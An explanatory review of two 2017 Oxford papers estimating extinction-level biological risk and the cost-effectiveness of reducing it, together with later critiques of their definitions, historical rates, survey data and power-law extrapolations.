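# Millett and Snyder-Beattie on extinction-level biological risk and the cost of reducing it

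## The two papers, their authors and the terms they use

In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, two researchers at the University of Oxford, published two papers in the journal *Health Security* on the worst disasters that disease could cause. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* they roughly estimate the chance that biological weapons or accidents with dangerous pathogens will cause human extinction. The chance they find is small, but they argue that reducing it is a cheap way to save years of human life, and much cheaper than preventing the small attacks that make up most of the historical record. In the two-page *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* they propose that the vast majority of the risk of a global biological catastrophe comes from human action rather than nature.

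Both papers belong to the field of biosecurity, which covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological events, especially deliberate ones.

### The authors and their institute

Millett and Snyder-Beattie worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including how it might go extinct. Snyder-Beattie was its director of research and Millett a senior research fellow. Those titles appear in the programme of FHI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), an event in Geneva in December 2017 that Millett chaired and where Snyder-Beattie spoke on the cost paper. It was held at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans such weapons. Millett, who has a degree in microbiology and a doctorate in international relations, had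 worked on the treaty for more than a decade after his studies, as deputy head and for a time acting head of the small office that supports it. Snyder-Beattie's doctorate is in zoology.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. According to its closing statement, the Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

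Both authors stayed in the field. The Nuclear Threat Initiative appointed Millett founding executive director of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on safeguards for the life sciences. *Council Member*, a profile from the engineering-biology consortium EBRC, lists the same post. Snyder-Beattie moved to Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff profile, *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, describes him as managing director for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, in charge of more than $200 million in grants. He therefore now oversees the kind of spending whose value the cost paper set out to estimate.

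### What counts as a global catastrophic biological risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote the human-agency paper as a reply to a proposed definition of "global catastrophic biological risks", or GCBRs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre on epidemics and biological attack, wanted a working definition of the term. Schoch-Spana and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* and invited experts from several disciplines to test it. *Health Security* printed ten commentaries in the same issue, including the human-agency paper. The Center's director, Tom Inglesby, explained the purpose in ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name* (2017), saying that many in the profession had recognised that such risks existed but had not named them or spent enough time on how they might arise.

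Under the Johns Hopkins definition, a GCBR is an event in which a biological agent could cause "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agent may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be released deliberately. Left unchecked, the event would cause great suffering and loss of life, and would do lasting damage to governments, economies, relations between states or the stability of societies. The Center set no minimum number of deaths, and it also had other harms in mind, such as widespread infertility.

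Strictly, a GCBR is a kind of event, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie also use the abbreviation for the total risk of all such events. They use this second sense when they say that most GCBR comes from human agency. Conn (2017), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, highlights the same short paper's practical proposal for a GCBR community in which health security specialists and people who study global catastrophe would work on their shared interests.

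In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues agreed with the Center that deaths alone are a poor measure. They argued that a disease that disables people for a long time could do more lasting damage than one that kills, because it could keep them from working and use up scarce resources. They objected to the word "sudden" in the Center's definition because several outbreaks, none of them catastrophic alone, might add up to a catastrophe, as might a biological attack combined with a cyber attack. They would also count slow harm, such as gradual genetic damage to a population.

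Palmer and colleagues also noted that the Center did not decide which past or possible events qualify. The historical cases show why that would be hard. Simonsen and Viboud, in *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, called the 1918 influenza the most recent global event to meet the definition. According to ContagionLive, HIV/AIDS may qualify, depending on one's perspective, but the 2009 H1N1 influenza does not. Yet Palmer and colleagues point out that the 2009 virus did escape control, partly because health systems delivered vaccine poorly. That pandemic did too little harm to count, so loss of control cannot be the whole test. Whether an event qualifies depends mostly on the word "extraordinary", which the definition does not quantify.

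An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic would be an existential catastrophe if it killed most people and the survivors never rebuilt civilisation, even though the species lived on. Extinction is a narrower term and means that no humans are left. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite only one recorded case of disease driving a mammal extinct, a rat species on Christmas Island.

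The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. If Simonsen and Viboud are right, it was a GCBR, but humanity recovered, so it was neither of the other two.

Most writers in this field place COVID-19 outside all three categories. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the duties of states, puts excess deaths at around fifteen million in 2020 and 2021 but still treats the effect on the world as slight compared with the catastrophes that might come. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, call COVID-19 a "warning shot". They also define a GCBR more strictly, as an event of tremendous scale that could severely damage human civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival. The 1918 influenza would probably not meet this definition either. The share of GCBR that comes from nature therefore depends on which definition is used.

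### The six-step scale

Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed numbers to compare costs, and the Johns Hopkins definition includes none, so they sorted biological threats into six loose, overlapping categories by the number of people killed.

| Category | Deaths | Frequency the authors assume |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Up to tens | About 1 a year |
| Event | Tens to thousands | 10% chance a year |
| Disaster | Thousands to tens of thousands | 1% chance a year |
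| Crisis | Between a disaster and a global catastrophe | No estimate |
| Global catastrophe | About 100 million | No estimate |
| Existential risk | Everyone | Several rough estimates |

The scale does not match the definition. The 1918 influenza, which killed 50 million people, falls short of a global catastrophe on the scale, though two epidemiologists writing in the same issue counted it as a GCBR. The scale counts only deaths, so the disabling disease that worried Palmer and colleagues would hardly register. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely define the top category as the total extinction of humanity, but one of their estimates also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation.

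The cost comparison also leaves out the two categories without an estimate, which fall between disasters and extinction. COVID-19 would belong in that range.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie drew on history for the first three categories. The "incidents" category covers biocrimes, in which someone uses a biological agent for a private purpose such as murder or extortion, and bioterrorism, which has a political or ideological aim. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific listed 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015, or 0.96 a year, and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or 1 a year. Together these come to nearly two a year, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one, which is within the range of 0.35 to 3.5 a year that they found in other counts.

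Very few of these incidents killed anyone, and many were hoaxes or threats. Gryphon's list of biocrimes includes one death. The only fatal bioterrorism incident was the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, which infected 17 people and killed five. That makes six deaths in 66 incidents. In their cost calculations, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume between one and ten deaths per incident, far more than the record supports. This overestimate biases the result against their own conclusion, because it makes preventing small attacks look more cost-effective than it is.

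The figure for events comes from biological warfare, meaning the use of biological weapons by states. Historians have documented seven state weapons programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994, and at least one was active in most years of the last century. Use was rarer, and the authors count 18 cases of use or possible use in the 85 years from 1915 to 2000. Dividing 18 by 85 gives 0.21, or "about a 20% chance per year".

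Strictly, this is an average number of uses per year, not a probability. If uses occurred at random, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 19%, so treating the average as a probability makes little difference. The larger problem is that the uses were not random. Many occurred during the great-power wars, and most took place before the Biological Weapons Convention, by countries that have since given up their programmes. For these reasons Millett and Snyder-Beattie cut the figure to 10%. Lowering it is easy to defend, but the size of the reduction is a judgement, and the historical record does not show that the figure should be divided by two rather than five.

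To estimate how many people such attacks kill, they used two sets of cases. The first comes from records of Japan's biological warfare in China, where attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties each and one attack set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The second consists of two outbreaks that some investigators have alleged to be unnatural: a release of anthrax from a single point that killed at least 66 people, and a regional anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases. They used the two smaller figures, 66 and 330, for events and the two larger ones for disasters, which they gave a 1% chance a year. On these numbers, a disaster is roughly a hundred times as deadly as an event and a tenth as likely.

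The estimates of severity rest on only four figures, which do not all measure the same thing. The 17,000 are cases and the 330 are casualties, while the scale is in deaths. Two of the four figures come from outbreaks that may have been natural, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say only that a link to biological warfare is feasible. They describe their data as "both sparse and sometimes controversial" and the true rate of attacks as highly uncertain.

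The result of a count also depends heavily on its starting date. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of weapons incidents and laboratory accidents, starts with the Biological Weapons Convention, and its compilers call their criteria "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". Starting there would remove most of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 18 cases and lower their 20% figure.

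The figure of 10% a year deserves little trust as a forecast of biological warfare, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie use it to compare orders of magnitude. The gaps they report between preventing extinction and preventing smaller attacks are a hundredfold or more, so an error in the historical rates by a factor of two or even five would not close them. Their estimates of the chance of extinction are much weaker, because there is no historical record to base them on.

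### Expected value

The expected value of an uncertain outcome is its size multiplied by its probability. Suppose an incident kills 5 people, an event 500 and a disaster 50,000, all within the authors' ranges for these terms. One incident a year gives 5 expected deaths a year, a 10% annual chance of an event gives 50, and a 1% annual chance of a disaster gives 500. The disaster accounts for most of the expected deaths, though it is the least likely of the three.

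A planner can value prevention in the same way. A programme that cuts the risk of disaster by a fifth, from 1% a year to 0.8%, saves 100 lives a year in expectation, while one that abolished incidents would save five. The first estimate depends on the assumed probability of disaster. If the true chance is 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the first programme saves ten lives a year and its advantage nearly disappears.

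The case for spending money to prevent extinction and the claim about human agency both depend on this multiplication. In the case for spending, the probability is far smaller and the loss far larger. The claim about human agency depends on it because natural disease has killed hundreds of millions of people, and biological weapons have killed very few by comparison. The weapons can still be the greater risk in expectation if the rare cases in which they kill on a vast scale are likely enough.

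## The claim that human action is the main source of catastrophic biological risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie proposed that the vast majority of GCBR comes from human agency rather than natural sources. They named this the anthropogenic GCBR hypothesis and called it an "unresolved question for future research". Conn, summarising the paper for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote that they "suggest" the hypothesis but did not mention that they considered it unresolved.

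"Human agency" covers accidental releases from laboratories as well as deliberate releases by states or terrorists, so the hypothesis could be true even if deliberate attacks were not the main danger. In the cost paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie rely on Gryphon Scientific's assessment of research on potentially pandemic pathogens (those judged able to spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe disease). Gryphon rated accidents and deliberate misuse as about equally serious. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* adds that once dangerous technology is widely available, almost anyone, including well-meaning hobbyists, could cause a disaster by mistake.

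The cost paper's argument for the hypothesis comes down to four premises:

1. Nature very rarely produces a disease that could end humanity.
2. Deliberate design could produce one that nature would not.
3. Some states or groups might want such a weapon.
4. The means of making one are spreading to more people.

Doubts about whether anyone would want to cause a catastrophe weaken the argument that attacks are a source of catastrophic risk, but they do not apply to accidents, which require no such motive.

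### How often nature produces such a disease

A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, so evolution tends to select against strains that are both very lethal and very contagious. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give this trade-off as one reason to think a natural pathogen is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also note that disease has rarely driven species extinct. The recorded cases they cite are mostly amphibians, along with the Christmas Island rat. The rat's extinction was not purely natural, because the disease probably arrived with black rats that came by ship.

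But the trade-off is only a tendency. The same paper lists Native American peoples whom European diseases almost wiped out. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki lost 98%. The worst losses came when several diseases reached people who had no immunity to any of them.

The best evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low is how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this to estimate upper limits on the yearly risk. If the chance of extinction each year is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million, so they treat higher rates as ruled out. With a risk of 1 in 87,000,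 it would have been one in ten. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three limits come to roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

This reasoning has an obvious weakness because only a species that survived can look back on its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a species must pass some further step, such as developing science, before it can measure its own age. In their simplest model, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however slow that step usually is. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would have done so early and would look back on a short past, whereas humans look back on a long one. The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop, which they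 find implausible.

The limits cover all natural causes together, including asteroids and volcanoes, and hold only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The risk from disease may have risen. Ten thousand years ago, a lethal infection might have killed one isolated band and left no trace for archaeologists. Today the same infection could travel by air to every large city. People also have more contact with wildlife now and keep animals in crowded farms where new infections can emerge. On the other hand, there are now vaccines and hospitals, and far more people live in far more places.

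Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that modern travel could make natural disease worse. They argue that natural disease would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year only if modern conditions had multiplied the earlier risk by at least 14, or by 870 under the strictest limit on that earlier risk. They add that if human activity pushed a natural risk to more than double the limit, human activity would still account for most of it.

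The first answer is useful because it shows how large the change would have to be. The second makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative. If a natural virus that spreads by aeroplane counts as a human-caused risk, then so do most pandemics, and the hypothesis gives no reason to worry about weapons or laboratories in particular.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-author of the 2019 study, discusses the same difficulty in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Ord concedes that it is hard to know whether modern changes have raised or lowered the risk from natural pandemics. He still thinks the risk of extinction is unlikely to be high, and expects most of the remaining danger to come from a permanent collapse of civilisation.

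Humanity's long survival is much weaker evidence about the risk of societal collapse. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the modern kind, in which cities depend on distant farms and factories, is far younger. A pandemic that kept enough people from work could cut off food and other essentials. Hunter-gatherers had no supply chains to lose, so their survival is weak evidence that modern societies would hold together.

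The evidence is weaker still for GCBRs that threaten neither extinction nor permanent collapse. The 1918 influenza was natural, and no known accident or attack has come close to its death toll. The Center for Global Development's *Estimated future mortality pathogens epidemic and pandemic potential* (2023) puts the chance of a somewhat smaller event, one as deadly as COVID-19, at 2–3% a year. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for extinction and least plausible for disasters on the scale of 1918.

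Even for extinction, showing that human-caused risk is larger than natural risk requires a reliable estimate of the human-caused risk, not just a limit on the natural one. Two of the cost paper's three models put human-caused risk mostly below 1 in 870,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they say this conclusion relies far more on speculation. Their worked examples are nuclear war and extreme climate change, and they mention biotechnology only as a possible future danger.

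### Whether design could escape nature's limits

According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no existing disease combines the worst levels of lethality, contagiousness, global reach and resistance to treatment, though each of these traits exists in some disease. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, the 1918 influenza reached almost every community in the world, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. Evolution is unlikely to bring such traits together, but someone designing a pathogen might try to. Researchers who meant no harm have already published experiments that made some viruses more contagious or more lethal, and the Soviet weapons programme worked on agents that resisted treatment.

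Lewis makes a broader argument in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, using the example of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. Natural enzymes carry out a fairly narrow range of reactions, and few do so as well as they could, because there was little selection pressure to improve them further. Enzyme engineering is a young field but has already produced enzymes for new reactions. Lewis infers that biotechnology may develop abilities with no precedent in nature, and thinks it optimistic to assume that all the dangers will be familiar.

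The enzyme example shows that not everything biologically possible has arisen in nature, but not that someone could build a pathogen with all the worst traits at once, since traits that exist separately may conflict in a single organism. An engineered pathogen would also keep evolving after release. Selection would favour the strains that spread best, whatever the designer intended, although this might happen too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

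Thorstad, a philosopher who has argued in a long series of posts that estimates of existential risk are too high, notes that an official assessment, Gryphon's report on the risks of modifying viruses, does not mention existential risk in about a thousand pages. The US government commissioned the report, and its largest modelled death toll is 80 million. The omission is weak evidence about extinction, since Gryphon was not asked to study it. 80 million deaths would exceed the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, so the report supports the idea that research could cause a GCBR.

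### Who might want such a weapon

Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state has tried to build a biological weapon capable of ending humanity. They argue that a state might want one as a deterrent if the Biological Weapons Convention broke down or international politics became less stable. Ord makes almost the same argument. Thorstad objects that states already have a more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that one sentence about deterrence is not enough to establish the danger.

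Thorstad is right that the argument needs more detail. A state without nuclear weapons might still see things differently, but it would threaten its own population along with everyone else's. A more likely route is a war in which a state uses a contagious weapon for a limited purpose and then loses control of it. States did not need to want extinction to use biological weapons on several continents during the two world wars.

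Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". They cite Robert Jay Lifton's book *Destroying the World to Save It*. Ord also says that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this is false, and that the research record is clear enough that Ord should not have repeated it. Thorstad had argued this in an earlier post about misleading examples, which Eevee (2023) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Epistemics (Part 2)*.

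The dispute depends on the difference between wanting mass death and wanting extinction. Aum's leader preached an Armageddon that the cult's followers would survive, and Lifton's title also implies that something would remain, so extinction is a poor description of the cult's aim. The cult was still willing to kill on a very large scale. According to Ord, its chemical attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands, and it tried and failed to turn anthrax into a weapon.

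The cost paper gives two other examples. One group, R.I.S.E., wanted to destroy most of humanity, but not all of it. The other, the Gaia Liberation Front, did call for human extinction, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote only its statement and report no attempt to act on it. They therefore offer almost no evidence of groups that both want extinction and have pursued it.

This weakens the argument about extinction much more than the claim about GCBR. A group that wanted to kill a hundred million people but spare its own members could cause a GCBR, and so could a group that misjudged how far its weapon would spread.

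### Who could make one

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that non-state groups have so far lacked the ability to cause a biological catastrophe. They worry that biotechnology is becoming more accessible and that more people have experience with it. Ord argues that people who want to destroy the world are very rare, but if the pool of people with the means grows thousands of times larger, it is more likely to include one.

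Thorstad counters by citing specialists who think such weapons are much harder to make than they sound. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, by Ord's account, but one of these specialists, a bioweapons expert, concluded that in twenty years it "really didn't get that far" in producing agents that met all the requirements of a useful weapon. Thorstad also cites a study of synthetic biology by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who list as "myths" the ideas that the field could be used to design radically new pathogens and that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect any real attack to involve an imperfect strain and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest.

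The Soviet case is good evidence that money and staff do not guarantee success. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the expert was judging usefulness in battle. An army wants a weapon it can control, so a pathogen could be a poor weapon and still cause a disaster by spreading around the world. The evidence is also old, since the programme ended in the early 1990s. A reader commenting under Thorstad's post similarly argues that, because the estimates run to 2100, evidence about what amateur biologists can do now cannot settle what they will be able to do in 2085.

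Thorstad goes further and says that most experts are deeply sceptical of high estimates, but expert opinion is divided and nobody has measured it well. Other readers replied that he had not shown that most experts are sceptical. He had named a group of health researchers at King's College London, an expert panel that one of them convened, and one other team of authors, which is too few to establish what a whole profession thinks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, the specialists' median for existential risk from biology rose to 1%, while forecasters with strong general records ended at 0.01%. The specialists were not a neutral sample, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

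Artificial intelligence has since become part of the argument about access. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that only four months later, in April 2025, OpenAI considered its models close to being able to make bioterrorist attacks substantially more likely and more frequent. Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience were more reassuring. They told Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, that biological weapons are difficult to make and that near-term AI might change this less than people think. Both views can be right if AI supplies knowledge faster than practical skill, in which case the remaining protection depends on how long that skill stays scarce.

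### How others took up the idea and what it means for priorities

The focus on human causes spread quickly among people who study catastrophic risk. At the Future of Humanity Institute's Geneva event in December 2017, the researcher Anders Sandberg spoke on how to predict "the most dangerous actors". Lewis's profile of GCBRs for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, brought the argument to readers who were deciding what to work on. The profile is not independent confirmation, because Lewis worked at the same institute as Snyder-Beattie and thanks him for discussions. Yassif and colleagues later concentrated on state weapons and how to change governments' intentions. Other writers did not adopt the ranking. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions would withstand a global catastrophe, lists natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate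 attacks side by side.

If human action is the main source of catastrophic biological risk, there is a stronger case for measures that would do nothing about natural disease, such as safer laboratories, stronger norms against biological weapons and efforts to avoid arms races. Some of these are cheap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted in 2017 that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

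The hypothesis does not imply that governments should neglect natural disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie stress that early detection, hospitals and the ability to treat symptoms help against an outbreak whatever its origin, though they expect these measures to do much less against a pathogen designed to defeat them. The larger source of risk also should not automatically receive more money, because the same sum might reduce the smaller one by more. If 90% of the risk came from human action and 10% from natural disease, and a given sum could remove either 1% of the former or 20% of the latter, spending it on natural disease would reduce the total risk by more than twice as much.

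## Three estimates of the chance of extinction from biological causes

Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed a probability of extinction to compare the cost of preventing it with the cost of preventing smaller attacks, but there are no past cases to count. They estimated the probability in three ways, using a survey of people at a conference on global catastrophe, an official assessment of laboratory research, and the sizes of past attacks and wars. Their results range from about 1 in 50 per century to about 1 in 600,000. They describe all of them as initial guesses that are useful for comparing orders of magnitude but are not reliable measures of the risk.

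### The 2008 survey

The highest estimate comes from the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, in which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people attending a conference in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For the biggest engineered pandemic in that period, the median answers were 30% for at least a million deaths, 10% for at least a billion and 2% for human extinction. For the biggest natural pandemic, they were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. The median estimate for extinction was therefore forty times as high for an engineered pandemic as for a natural one.

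In their results, Millett and Snyder-Beattie give this model a range of 0.0005 to 0.02. The lower number is the median for natural pandemics and the upper number is the median for engineered ones, so the range covers two different risks and is not a margin of error. An estimate of the danger from weapons should use only the upper number, 2%, and an estimate of all biological risk should add the two. The margin of error on the 2% is unknown, though Lewis notes that the individual answers varied considerably.

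The survey estimates the probability of extinction directly, without a chain of assumptions. Its weaknesses are that the results don't include the respondents' reasons and that the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. They do not state how many people answered. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that nobody had tested beforehand whether the respondents were good at judging probabilities.

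### Accidents and misuse in research

The laboratory model starts from Gryphon Scientific's report on gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the US government paused funding for such work in October 2014, and the National Institutes of Health then gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract to assess the research's risks and benefits.

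Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from the report's estimate that an accident in American research has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year of starting a global pandemic. They double this because Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents. They then multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance a year that research somewhere causes a pandemic. Finally, they assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, which gives a chance of between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million a year. Lewis's summary of the model gives the same result but a higher starting range, 0.01% to 0.2%, which would not produce it.

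The starting figure is partly a guess. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes Gryphon's admission that its absolute risks depend on a "weak estimate" of how often laboratory workers become infected. Gryphon knew of no infections over twenty years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza. It assumed that three had gone unreported, which gives a rate of 0.15% per laboratory per year. It also estimated that about 0.4% of infections would start a pandemic. For 100 laboratories, these figures give a 0.06% chance of a pandemic each year, or one in about 1,700 years. Klotz thinks the 0.4% could be fifty times too low, because one infected researcher might start a pandemic directly, without the separate local outbreak that Gryphon included as a step.

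Klotz also uses Gryphon's figures to show that laboratories with stricter containment should have a much lower infection rate, about 3% of the rate for seasonal influenza. The most frequent accidents may therefore involve the viruses least able to threaten humanity, and a single extinction factor for all research pandemics does not account for that difference.

That factor of 1 in 10,000 is the weakest step. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it "somewhat arbitrary" but also excessively conservative. Nothing in Gryphon's report supports it, since the worst case modelled there is 80 million deaths, about 1% of the world's population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite a suggestion that an escaped modified pathogen could kill up to a billion people, but that would still leave most people alive. The final estimate is proportional to the factor, so using 1 in 100 instead would make it 100 times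 higher, and using 1 in a billion would make it 100,000 times lower.

Thorstad, criticizing a different estimate, doubts that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. A reader replied that he should consider 10,000 pandemics of all kinds, some of which would be far more lethal than COVID-19. The reader is right about the comparison, but humanity has had far too few pandemics to test a rate of 1 in 10,000.

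The Center for Global Development put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. Applying the same factor of 1 extinction per 10,000 pandemics to these ordinary pandemics would give a risk of 0.02–0.03% per century, more than the laboratory model's highest figure of 0.008%. Research would be the greater danger only if the pandemics it started were much more likely than others to cause extinction, and the calculation does not measure that.

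### Extending the pattern of past attacks and wars

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's last method uses a power law. If the law holds from one casualty upwards, the chance that an attack causes at least x casualties is x^(−k), where k sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons they use k = 0.5, so an attack ten times as large is about three times as rare. Expected deaths therefore rise with attack size, because deaths increase faster than probability falls.

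At 5 billion deaths, the formula gives (5 × 10^9)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000 attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that extinction follows so many deaths, through the breakdown of society or other effects. The resulting chance of extinction is 1.4 in a million a year.

The exponent comes from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007). Their database held more than 28,000 attacks since 1968, but they fitted the power law only to the 10,878 that injured or killed someone. Only 19 of these involved chemical or biological weapons. The nerve gas attack in Tokyo accounts for about 96% of their casualties, and Clauset and colleagues warn that its recorded toll is too high. They also counted injuries and deaths together, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the exponent to deaths alone.

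The assumption of one attack a year does not match this fit. The law was fitted to attacks that hurt someone, so it should be multiplied by the number of such attacks each year. Clauset and colleagues' data contain 19 in about 38 years, or one every two years, and using that rate would halve the estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rate includes hoaxes and threats, and only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents behind it killed anyone. Using the rate of fatal bioterrorism, one attack in 42 years, would divide the estimate by about forty.

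Small changes in the exponent matter far more. Clauset and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.2, and a change of only 0.1 alters the answer about ninefold:

| Exponent | Chance that an attack kills over 5 billion | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 810 | 120 in a million |
| 0.4 | 1 in 7,600 | 13 in a million |
| 0.5 (used in the paper) | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 in a million |
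| 0.6 | 1 in 660,000 | 0.15 in a million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6.2 million | 0.016 in a million |

One standard error either way covers a more than 7,000-fold range, which does not include any uncertainty about whether the law applies.

For war, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.41 from the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman. In *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (2001), he plotted the severity of wars between states from 1820 to 1997 and found that it closely followed a power law. With this exponent, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that each war has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. They assume one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and a 10% chance that extinction follows. This gives a 0.5 in a million chance of extinction each year.

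Millett and Snyder-Beattie support the 10% share for biological weapons by noting that states used such weapons in both world wars and developed them during the Cold War. But biological weapons caused only a small part of the deaths in the world wars, so this history is weak evidence about what would kill 5 billion people.

The calculation also contains a mistake that makes the estimate too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie leave out the second constant in Cederman's equation, which sets where the line starts. This amounts to assuming that the law holds for wars with as few as one death, but the data, from the Correlates of War project, include only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. If the law starts there, the chance that a war passes 5 billion deaths is about 1 in 560, and the extinction risk rises seventeenfold to about 9 in a million a year.

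### How far a power law can stretch

Lewis calls using these laws an "extremely large leap of extrapolation". The largest chemical or biological attack in Clauset and colleagues' data caused about 5,000 casualties, so the terrorism model extrapolates a million times beyond the data. The gap for war is smaller but still several hundredfold, since each world war killed on the order of ten million people by the count Cederman cites. Lewis warns that other factors may dominate in events this large and produce a different distribution.

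A power law sets no upper limit on deaths. Under the terrorism formula, an attack that kills at least 5 billion people has a roughly one-in-three chance of killing at least 50 billion, which is more people than exist. The law must therefore fail somewhere below 50 billion deaths, but the data do not show where.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives some reason to expect a power law for wars within the observed range. It attributes the pattern to a risk of further escalation that persists as wars between states grow. Civil wars, by contrast, tend to de-escalate once they become very large. This mechanism explains why a war might grow from thousands of deaths to millions, but it is not evidence that a pathogen could reach the last survivors.

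Other distributions give very different estimates. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) fitted 111 types of distribution to yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, measured as a share of the world's population. The median yearly chance of extinction across these fits was zero, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would almost certainly have died out during those six centuries.

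Grilo therefore gives more weight to power laws fitted only to the deadliest years. Above about 0.1% of the population, the frequency of such years falls much faster as the death toll rises, and a fit to the 32 worst years gives an extinction risk of about 9 in a trillion per year. But the early data are poor. Peter Brecke, who collected the data, guessed that they include only 3–5% of conflict deaths in 1400, and called his corrections little better than a wild guess.

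Grilo had reached similarly tiny figures for terrorism and for a separate set of wars. He contrasts his approach in the post on those wars, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, with that of the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose power law gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. The researcher Stephen Clare had used Braumoeller's figures to estimate a 0.95% chance of extinction from war between 2023 and 2099.

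Clare replied that his own estimate had been too high but that Grilo had overcorrected. He argued that world trade and new weapons had made larger wars possible, so wars from earlier centuries were a poor guide. He also distrusted a result that implied one extinction-level war in 15 trillion years, because almost no evidence could then change anyone's mind. Grilo answered that the figure was a starting point drawn from history, not his final judgement.

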